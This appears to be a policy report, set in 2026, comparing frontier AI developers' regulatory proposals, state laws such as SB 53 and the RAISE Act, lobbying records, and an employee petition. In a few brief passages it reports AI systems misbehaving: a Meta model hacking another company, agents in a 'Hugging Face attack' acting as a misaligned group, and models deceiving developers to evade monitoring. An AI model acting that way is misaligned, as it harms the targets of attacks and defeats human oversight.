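OpenAI now accepts state audits. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published in July, names independent audits as one of three core elements that state laws should share, along with published risk assessments and incident reporting. OpenAI still prefers federal technical assessments because Washington could set one standard for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. In September it nonetheless backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent assessment organizations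 and AB 1405 on the registration and independence of AI auditors.

Meta relies on its own governance. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the company's independent board will approve the safety criteria for model releases and review whether releases meet them. This could restrain Meta in practice, but no law requires the company to keep the arrangement.

In September, Amodei proposed a more intrusive check than any of these. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could examine training as well as finished models, verify safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors and has since started working with such evaluators.

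### Stopping a release

**Anthropic.** In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes, which cannot carry passengers until they meet technical standards, and took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. Anthropic's framework offers several versions of the power to block a release and suggests that governments could start with a lighter one. In its main example, an agency could act on four grounds:

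- the required reports or evaluation are missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it from releasing more models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests limits on this power. One would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, and another would require it to seek a remedy in court. Under the first limit, the agency might not be able to stop a dangerous model if the developer and its evaluator both missed the danger. The system would therefore depend heavily on evaluators, who Anthropic says are still in short supply.

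Amodei (2026) has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, which outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and a slower pace of frontier development. The government could block training as well as releases, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*. Amodei still calls a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes developers can build AI safely.

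**OpenAI.** OpenAI wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test the most capable models. But the evaluator cannot block a release under the company's June blueprint, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out. In September Lehane wrote that governments should agree on safety standards for when development should slow or stop, and that OpenAI would hold back systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

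OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published the same day as Amodei's essay, calls for more than testing. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people," and want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

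In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point about the first principle, because a limit that evolves can always be raised. The second principle could tightly constrain a developer if an outside authority decided whether its safeguards were sufficient, but the principle names no such authority.

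**Google** proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) that the industry would fund and a federal department would supervise. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its published framework and applied appropriate standards. Google argues that a FARO could pay market salaries, hire experts and keep up with the technology better than a traditional agency. It cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

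Pielemeier and colleagues classify the proposal as certification rather than a discretionary government power to block. If the FARO could enforce its rules as strictly as FINRA does, the difference might be smaller than it looks, since a false attestation would have consequences. But the developer would still judge its own model first.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in July, and Fortune (2026) collected objections to it. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said self-regulation would necessarily create conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise plan for moving beyond it.

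**Microsoft.** Microsoft's 2023 blueprint is stricter than any of these proposals in one respect. A new regulator would license the most capable models before deployment, as well as the data centers that train them, whereas under Anthropic's plan an agency would step in when it found a violation. Operators of critical infrastructure would also have "safety brakes" to disconnect a misbehaving AI system.

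The plan is three years old, so Microsoft may no longer want every part of it. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, recently said in an interview that "there is no path forward without regulation," VandeHei and Allen reported. His remark is consistent with licensing or almost any milder rule.

**Meta.** Mark Zuckerberg first laid out his view in a July op-ed in the Wall Street Journal, asking whether a few institutions would control superintelligence or everyone would have it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He published a much longer essay on August 10. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) noted that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

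Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, so that officials could learn about a model early without delaying it. He warns that holding back a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. His worry about concentration also gives him a reason to distrust any authority that decides who may release a powerful model.

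Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree partly about how much time safety work needs and how damaging the delay would be. If a developer trained three generations of models in a year, Amodei's waiting period would keep it from using its newest model to build the next for a total of 180 to 270 days of that year. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination would let American companies slow down without giving up their lead. If Zuckerberg is right that a single month could matter, that coordination would have to include foreign competitors or be very effective at holding them back.

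Open-weight models make the choice harder because a government can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Any review of these models therefore has to come before release to be of much use. Google and OpenAI both signed statements supporting open weights in the summer of 2026. Anthropic did not sign the main industry letter, though it said it had never advocated a ban, according to Willison (2026). Meta, which rejects review before release, was publishing the weights of new models that August.

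### Which government should decide

None of the five developers treats state laws as the ideal permanent arrangement, but they set different conditions for replacing those laws. Anthropic would accept Congress overriding state law only if the federal regime were at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals, and only for the specific functions the federal law covers. Complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from other claims under state law.

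OpenAI (2026) supports overriding state laws on the same frontier risks once a "comprehensive" federal framework exists. A fairly weak law could arguably meet that condition but not Anthropic's. Until then, OpenAI favors what it calls reverse federalism, in which states pass matching laws and Congress eventually adopts the shared elements. Lehane argued in July that states should not manage national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, because federal experts have better resources and access to classified systems.

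Google says it has supported state laws on frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, but it wants the federal government to lead on national security. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has criticized the current patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules." Zuckerberg's essay focuses on cooperation between developers and the federal government.

### The White House Accord

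SpaceX, which owns xAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia have accepted outside auditing in principle through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leading developers signed the accord, which contains voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

On December 3 the White House announced dates for carrying out the Accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Amodei writes that the Accord also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

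If a policy document doesn't mention a measure, that is only weak evidence that the developer opposes it. Zuckerberg's August essay did not mention external audits, but Meta agreed to hire an auditor within four months.

The Accord's main advantage over legislation is speed, since even Illinois will not require audits until 2028. But a company that misses the December deadline breaks no law. If its auditor drafted a harsh report in March and the company ended the contract, the company would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure. Under the Illinois act, the same company would still have to complete an audit that year and publish a summary.

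A voluntary promise also does not cover developers that decline to make it, and developers that do make it have a reason to drop it if they fall behind. Public evidence that companies kept their earlier White House promises was patchy. Amodei, whose company signed the Accord, wrote two months later that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

SB 53 could partly address this weakness. If a company wrote its Accord promises into its safety framework, California could enforce them until the company publicly changed the framework.

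Some positions outside the five are harder to classify. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, responded favorably to Amodei's September essay, but supporting its general direction does not commit him to a particular law. Pielemeier and colleagues count Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, among the competitors that have pushed back against the leading companies' calls for regulation.

### What the employees asked for

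On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They worried that AI could soon automate AI research, that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down by itself.

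The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, who strongly supports the petition, reproduced a count by employer from its first day:

| Company | Signers | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The percentages are rough because the employee totals come from LinkedIn, and they understate support among senior researchers. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. People who did not sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen the statement.

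Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, which made a narrow request. At Meta, chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed it, as did a vice president of AI research and the director of alignment and risk. Less than two weeks later, Zuckerberg published his warning against even a month's delay. A person can consistently want the tools for a future slowdown and oppose delaying a release today, but the petition and the warning give lawmakers very different impressions of what Meta's experts think.

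Accounts differ on whether xAI staff signed. On July 29, thezvi called them conspicuously absent, but a day later Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) listed xAI among the signers' employers. The number of signatures was still rising, so xAI staff may have signed after thezvi wrote.

Some employees want more than the petition requested. According to reporting that VandeHei and Allen summarize, many at OpenAI and Anthropic believed by late November that their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei partly confirmed this. Outside the companies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought the petition's phrase "emerging risks" understated the danger.

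Disagreeing with an employer may also be getting harder. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, told the company's oversight bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the petition made popular, and the three count 394 OpenAI signers. This is one side of an employment dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. If they are right that their former colleagues are afraid, later silence from OpenAI's staff will be weak evidence that the staff agree with its policies.

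### Why the positions moved

Anthropic and OpenAI changed their positions substantially in a year. When Anthropic published its SB 53 compliance framework at the end of 2025, it recommended transparency measures as the next steps. Six months later it proposed ways to block releases, and by November 2026 Amodei also wanted a power over training.

In 2025, OpenAI asked California to harmonize its rules with national and global standards. In its June 2026 policy agenda, the company endorsed the California, New York and Illinois laws. Its position then changed within eight weeks. On July 15, Lehane warned against "policy creep" and told states to leave technical reviews to federal experts. On September 9, he called for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and backed California's plan for independent risk assessments.

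The other companies fit this pattern less closely. Microsoft had already proposed licensing in 2023. Google's white paper builds on frameworks and state laws that the company says it supported before. Meta declined to sign the European Code of Practice in 2025 and still rejects the most demanding proposals, although it has joined the Accord.

Companies attribute their own changes in position to new evidence of risk. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four California bills it backed in September, but reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. Amodei said he wanted a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. Anthropic made its June proposals before the attack and based them mainly on the hacking abilities of Claude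 Mythos Preview.

The dates fit this explanation quite well. In the eight weeks between Lehane's two essays, OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, and METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of it. But California also opened an investigation of OpenAI in that period, which gave the company a legal reason to sound cooperative too.

Public pressure may help explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all made statements on November 30. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, after midterm elections in which voters signaled that they were "unhappy about AI," according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A company that expects a law has good reason to publish its preferred version before the drafting starts. This explanation is less convincing for the proposals from June and September,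 unless the companies anticipated the election result.

**Commercial interest.** In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. On this view, Amodei is not the right person to set the pace, even if his concern is sincere. The White House adviser David Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture, a charge that a later section examines.

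A company's call for regulation does not by itself show its motive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes America's leading developers as increasingly agreeing that a slowdown may be necessary but that none of them can risk starting one alone. A developer frightened of its own models would therefore want a rule that binds everyone, but so would a developer that only wanted to protect its lead.

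Steps that a company takes alone and against its commercial interest are better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic says it delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. OpenAI says it has slowed development for safety reasons in the past. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and a short delay can have commercial or technical causes that outsiders never hear about. Embedded evaluators could eventually check such claims.

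Commercial interest explains the differences between the proposals better than it explains what they have in common. Google favors a regulator that the industry would fund and help to run. Meta, which gives away some of its models and is trying to spread them widely, objects most strongly to delay. Anthropic, which has a lead to protect, wants the whole industry to slow down together. Yet in 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all proposed more outside scrutiny of themselves than any American law then required. By December, Congress had not passed a law requiring that scrutiny.

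## How companies oppose or rewrite a bill

In 2024 and 2025, most of the developers that now propose outside audits opposed the first frontier AI bills, asked for changes to them, or let trade associations do both. A company that cannot stop a bill can still try to remove an audit, narrow a definition or make a public report confidential. These changes attract less attention than a veto, but they change what the law requires. Many of them can be traced through the drafts that California and New York published.

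### Where companies can intervene

A California bill goes through committees in both houses before the final votes. Companies register a formal position by writing to the committee's chair or the bill's author. A letter marked "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended" lists the changes that would win the writer's support or end its opposition. The writer can request more changes even after the bill is amended. In September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations thanked State Senator Scott Wiener for improving SB 53, then listed further changes they wanted.

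A trade association can oppose a bill on behalf of members that take no public position themselves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed nine associations that opposed SB 53 outright or unless it was amended. Anthropic was the only frontier developer listed on either side. Google and Meta belong to one of the nine, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, but neither company registered a position of its own. Readers cannot tell whether the two companies drafted the association's letter, went along with it, or disagreed with it.

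Once both houses have passed a bill, a company can ask the governor to veto it. It can also write to the governor earlier, while legislators are still making changes and want to avoid a veto. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes another option for New York's governor, called a "chapter amendment," in which the governor signs the bill that the legislature passed and legislative leaders introduce a second bill that changes it.

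Lobbying continues after a law passes because agencies fill in the details. Each year, California's technology department must consult industry representatives, among others, before recommending which developers SB 53 should cover. New York's new AI office can write regulations. In Europe, developers commented on drafts of the Code of Practice before deciding whether to sign it.

| Channel | What the public can see | What it usually cannot see |
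|---|---|---|
| Letters to legislators | Registered positions and excerpts in committee analyses | Calls, meetings and suggested wording |
| "Unless amended" positions | The requests | Which requests the writer would trade away |
| Trade associations | The group's position and often its member list | Who drafted the letter and which members dissented |
| Requests to a governor | The governor's message and any letter that someone releases | What it took to win or prevent a signature |
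| Codes and guidance | Published drafts, formal comments and the final text | Informal contact with the drafters |

Lobbying reports provide only some of the missing information. Federal law currently requires a company to file them once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on its own lobbying or $3,500 on an outside firm. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) found no Senate filing between 2008 and 2025 for 185 of the 836 companies it studied, though those companies may still have lobbied below the thresholds. For the others, the filings show how much they spent and how many lobbyists they used, but not what a lobbyist asked a senator to change.

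### SB 1047 and the requests from Anthropic

SB 1047 would have required more than disclosure. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure they could shut the model down. They would also have had to hire independent auditors, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the computing cost of training for a first offense and 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a $100 million model, that is up to $10 million and $30 million, compared with SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation.

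OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should set such rules. Google registered as "oppose unless amended." Meta registered "concerns" and complained about the lack of test benchmarks. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also training large models, endorsed the bill. Some elected officials also opposed it. On August 19, 2024, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly speaker that the bill still had "substantial problems" after a round of amendments.

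Anthropic took the "support if amended" position. In a July letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to sue a developer over inadequate safety measures before anyone had been hurt. It argued that nobody yet knew the best measures, so a state agency could easily require the wrong ones. It wanted the state to punish companies for causing catastrophes and otherwise let them experiment.

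Suppose a developer publishes a weak safety protocol in January and releases a model in March. Under the July text, the state could sue in April, arguing that the protocol did not give reasonable assurance against a catastrophe. Under Anthropic's version, the state could act in April only if the developer had failed to publish or follow its protocol, had lied about it, or had created an imminent catastrophic risk. If the model then contributed to a catastrophe in June, the protocol's weakness would count against the developer in court.

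A month later, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own version. By its account, the main requests had fared as follows:

| What Anthropic asked for in July 2024 | What it found in the August text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another agency received some of its powers |
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to narrow cases | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders under the whole bill |
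| Let the quality of a company's protocol affect its liability | Adopted |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not adopted |
| Extend the incident deadline from 72 hours to 15 days | Not adopted |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not adopted |

Wiener told TechCrunch that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

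Anthropic weakened the bill, and it said openly that it wanted to. Its requests would have removed most of the state's power to enforce a safety standard before a disaster. Liability is a real substitute, but it deters the worst catastrophes least, because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. Still, the company named the provisions it disliked, explained why and offered replacements, so legislators could judge each request separately.

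Anthropic overstated at least one factual claim when it wrote that the identity checks on cloud customers duplicated existing federal requirements. The Commerce Department had only proposed such a rule, and the proposal covered foreign customers.

In August, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it said it was not certain. It did not directly ask him to sign. The company also said that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. It proposed such rules 22 months later, so its shift in 2026 was not simply a reversal.

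Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Anthropic's main complaints were different, so granting all of its requests would not have resolved Newsom's objections. Those objections also don't fully explain his later decisions, because a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which also depends on a computing threshold and places most of its duties on the largest companies.

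### Thirteen changes to SB 53

Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill that drew on the expert report Newsom had commissioned after the veto. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that mostly strengthened the bill, and Wiener accepted them. The amendments added requirements for developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2030 and to tell the state when a model first crossed a danger threshold its developer had set.

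On September 5, Wiener narrowed the bill again. The committee's September analysis listed 13 changes made "to address opposition concerns" without identifying which opponent had requested each one. The table compares these changes with public requests from companies and trade groups. "The coalition" is a group of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce.

| Bill in July 2025 | Bill in September 2025 | Closest public request |
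|---|---|---|
| Annual audits from 2030 | None | None in the letters quoted in July, which responded to a text without audits |
| Main duties start at $100 million in revenue | $500 million | OpenAI asked for exemptions for smaller developers; the coalition opposed tests based on size |
| Covers a large developer's less powerful models too | Covers only models above the computing threshold | The coalition asked for a focus on the most advanced models |
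| Attorney general can redefine who is covered | Technology department only makes recommendations | The coalition objected to the attorney general's power |
| Separate definitions of dangerous capability and catastrophic risk | One combined, narrower definition | The coalition asked for unified terms |
| Few exemptions from catastrophic risk | Exempts publicly available information, minor contributions and lawful federal activity | The coalition asked for similar exemptions |
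| Safety protocol "in specific detail" | Description of the company's approach | The coalition and the Chamber of Progress called the required detail excessive |
| Some incidents reportable before anyone is hurt | Most require death or injury | The coalition asked for fewer "vague triggers" |
| Ban on false statements | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | None quoted |
| Fines up to $10 million | Up to $1 million | The coalition later called even $1 million excessive |
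| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Employees only | Anthropic had asked for this in SB 1047 |
| Cities and counties may add rules | State law overrides local rules | None quoted |
| Risk assessments of internal use published | Confidential summaries sent to the state | The coalition and the Chamber of Progress warned against detailed publication |

Seven of the 13 changes broadly match requests that trade groups had made by July. For example, the coalition had complained that the bill covered models that could "assist in a cyberattack," something ordinary software can also do. By September, the bill counted a cyberattack toward catastrophic risk only if the model carried it out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed a model to help shut down a power grid, that clause probably wouldn't apply.

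The coalition did not get everything it wanted. It had suggested leaving out theft by deception, blackmail and cyber threats, but the final definition still includes theft by false pretense, extortion and autonomous cyberattacks. In July, Wiener agreed to give companies 30 days to correct minor violations before paying a fine. By September that grace period was gone, and the coalition was asking for 60 days.

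The higher revenue threshold is harder to explain. The coalition had argued that a law based on company size would miss small developers that can build dangerous models. It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million made that problem worse. Either another opponent wanted the change, or the coalition cared less about small developers' models than it claimed in its letters.

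The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, criticized SB 53's "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold," but the July bill had no such threshold. The bill's threshold was a number of computing operations, and the $100 million test that the committee was about to add concerned revenue. The group may have been working from an earlier draft, since it also objected to a phrase missing from the definition its letter cited. Legislators who relied on the letter would still have misunderstood whom the bill covered.

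The narrower definition of an incident mattered within a year. The July bill would have required developers to report losing control of a model if this damaged property, including intangible property. They would also have had to report a model that deceived them to get around monitoring, whether or not the deception increased catastrophic risk. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general would have received the report in confidence, so the public might still have learned nothing from it.

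The coalition had asked in July for vague triggers to be removed but had not singled out property damage, so its letter does not show who wanted that cut. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after the cuts, praising its reliance on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates." The narrower duties therefore suited at least one supporter as well as the bill's opponents.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

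On August 11, 2025, midway between the two versions of SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the governor. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Code of Practice, or entered a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified on both counts, because it had just announced that it would sign the code and already had an agreement with CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models.

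OpenAI published its lobbying letter the next day, so the public could read all of it. Critics said it misled readers about SB 53, the main California bill on the subject. The letter doesn't mention SB 53, so it contains no direct claim about the bill's text that could be false, and the criticism has to rest on what a reader would infer.

Lehane wrote, with fairly good support, that the European code has requirements similar to many that California was considering, although the code makes less of the information public. But he asked California to accept a company's signature on the code without proof that the company complied. California could not have enforced the code against a signatory that ignored it.

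The federal agreement would have been a much weaker substitute. OpenAI had volunteered to let CAISI test its models for capabilities relevant to national security. Such tests can reveal things a state would struggle to find out, but they do not require a company to publish a safety framework, report incidents to California or protect whistleblowers. Lehane's proposal would therefore have let a voluntary agreement on national security testing replace legal duties in all of these other areas.

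Other passages describe problems that the bill did not have:

- Lehane warned that a liability regime could push startups out of California and urged the state to exempt them. SB 53 created no new liability for damage caused by a model, and since July its duties had applied only to developers with more than $100 million in revenue.
- He wrote that federal and European bodies could perform safety testing "that a state simply cannot do." SB 53 did not ask the state to test any models.
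- He warned against a version of the California Environmental Quality Act for AI. Under that law, public agencies review the environmental effects of projects before approving them. SB 53 required no one's approval for a model.

The texts therefore partly support the critics. A governor who knew the bill only from the letter could easily have imagined that it burdened startups, put state officials in charge of testing and delayed releases. But Lehane was writing about California's approach in general, and he could reply that each warning concerned what the state might do in future. That defense is weaker for the small-company exemption, which he presented as something the state still needed to protect even though the bill already included it.

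OpenAI did not get the exemption it wanted. Under the final act, California can accept a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal standard is at least as strict, so a voluntary agreement with one company would not be enough.

### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act after passing it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Trade groups representing Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft opposed it. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, also criticized it, though the company later supported the law.

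Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill until December. Her office then sent back a copy with the original text crossed out and replaced with language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). MultiState reports that she threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused such a replacement. After an initial stalemate, legislative leaders won a few changes that strengthened her proposal, according to City & State New York (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Hochul signed the original bill on December 19 on the condition that legislators amend it. The amendment she signed in March 2026 repealed and replaced the entire article that the legislature had passed.

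| | Passed in June 2025 | After the March 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Depends on the cost of computing | Most duties start at $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent that risk | Company follows its own published framework |
| Size of harm | 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
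| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State office that can write AI rules | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The most important loss was the ban on releasing dangerous models. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the ban as applying to models that the developer judged too risky, so the state would not have reviewed each release. But a company that released a model after concluding it posed an unreasonable risk would have broken the law. Under the final act, such a release is illegal only if the company also violates its own framework or a disclosure duty.

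Developers also no longer have to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists that duty among those in the passed bill. The passed bill did not require independent audits, so the later changes did not remove them. California's Assembly committee said the RAISE Act required audits, but it linked to a version earlier than the one New York passed.

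Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and may have improved it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a memo in which Hochul described the 72 hours as starting when a company determines that an incident has occurred. Under that wording, a slow internal investigation could have delayed the report indefinitely. The final text closes that gap by also counting from when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

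Hochul's stated reason for the rewrite was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Some of the passed text was vague, such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate" safeguards, which leave a lot for courts to decide, although negligence law routinely uses similar terms. But vagueness does not explain the tenfold cut in the maximum fines, which were already specific.

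In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor, said the law had passed despite "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms." He did not say who had spent the money or what it had achieved. City & State reported that California's SB 53 became law only after significant changes at the behest of AI developers. New York's law now has the same definition of a reportable incident that California narrowed in September 2025, so if that report is right, lobbying in Sacramento would have affected New York's law even if no one had lobbied in Albany.

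### The record in Europe

The European dispute was mainly about which companies should have duties under the law. Suppose a hospital supplier uses Google's model to build a tool for sorting patients. Google, Microsoft and others wanted the law to regulate companies like the supplier instead of the model's developer, according to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). The paper, which draws on research published that year, also reports that large technology companies lobbied the US government to influence European officials indirectly. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany pressed their own governments to resist rules for general-purpose models.

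They lost on the central point, since the AI Act places duties directly on developers of general-purpose models. Negotiations then moved to the Code of Practice, which Meta still declined to sign.

### What a study of 2,664 comments found

Most research on AI lobbying has to rely on what companies put in writing. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal rule proposals and requests for information about AI, all from proceedings that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. They excluded very short submissions and mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its output against a set they had labeled by hand.

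The study tested a theory called information capture, in which companies gain control of a decision by flooding regulators with technical material. It found little support for the theory in the comments. After adjusting for length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from individual businesses. University comments cited about eight times as many research articles as business comments did. Businesses were also not especially prone to citing their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organizations of several kinds.

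Tran and colleagues found that individual businesses cited mostly websites, while trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate. They interpret this as a division of labor in which companies make informal arguments and associations make the legal case. The coalition's letters on SB 53 fit this interpretation, since they went through the bill clause by clause and cited the governor's expert report at length.

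Citation counts are a limited measure of evidence. A developer that describes an unpublished safety test may tell a regulator more than a university that cites ten articles. Tran and colleagues also suggest that industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a delaying tactic, but their data on how often companies cite sources don't show why companies ask for evidence. The study covers federal agencies and AI policy of every kind, so its findings may not apply to a state legislature negotiating over frontier models.

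The study also does not measure whether the comments worked. Tran and colleagues cite research by Love on 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments in those rules came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discuss a comment to reject it and protect themselves in court. Tran and colleagues also cite research finding that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but computational studies of large numbers of comments find at best weak links between what commenters request and what they get.

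### From a changed text to a cause

The drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act show where a ban was removed or a fine reduced, and letters can show that someone had asked for the change beforehand. Neither proves that the request caused the change. Wiener may have accepted a trade group's amendment because he found it persuasive, because Newsom's office wanted the same thing, or because he was short of votes. A shortage of votes seems unlikely for SB 53, which had passed the Senate 37 to 0 and the Assembly committee 10 to 0 before he narrowed it. Avoiding a veto is a more plausible reason, but the negotiations were private, so outsiders can't confirm it.

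A company's motive is even harder to establish. A company that asks for a longer reporting deadline may want to hide bad news, or it may want its engineers to deal with an emergency before they report it. Anthropic gave the second reason when it asked for 15 days in 2024, but a company that wanted to hide bad news would probably have given the same reason.

The documents are more useful for judging conduct, because they show whether a company described a bill accurately, identified the clause it disliked and offered a replacement. Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 do well on these tests, apart from the claim about federal rules. OpenAI's letter on California regulation offered an alternative, but one that would have excused OpenAI from duties the bill imposed, and several of the letter's warnings did not apply to the bill. There is much less evidence for judging Google and Meta on SB 53, because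 the opposition on record came from their trade association.

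## Campaign money for and against regulation

In the 2026 midterm elections, people and companies in the AI industry funded campaigns on both sides of the dispute over regulation. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light rules and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its main rival, Public First Action, supports stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate races, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

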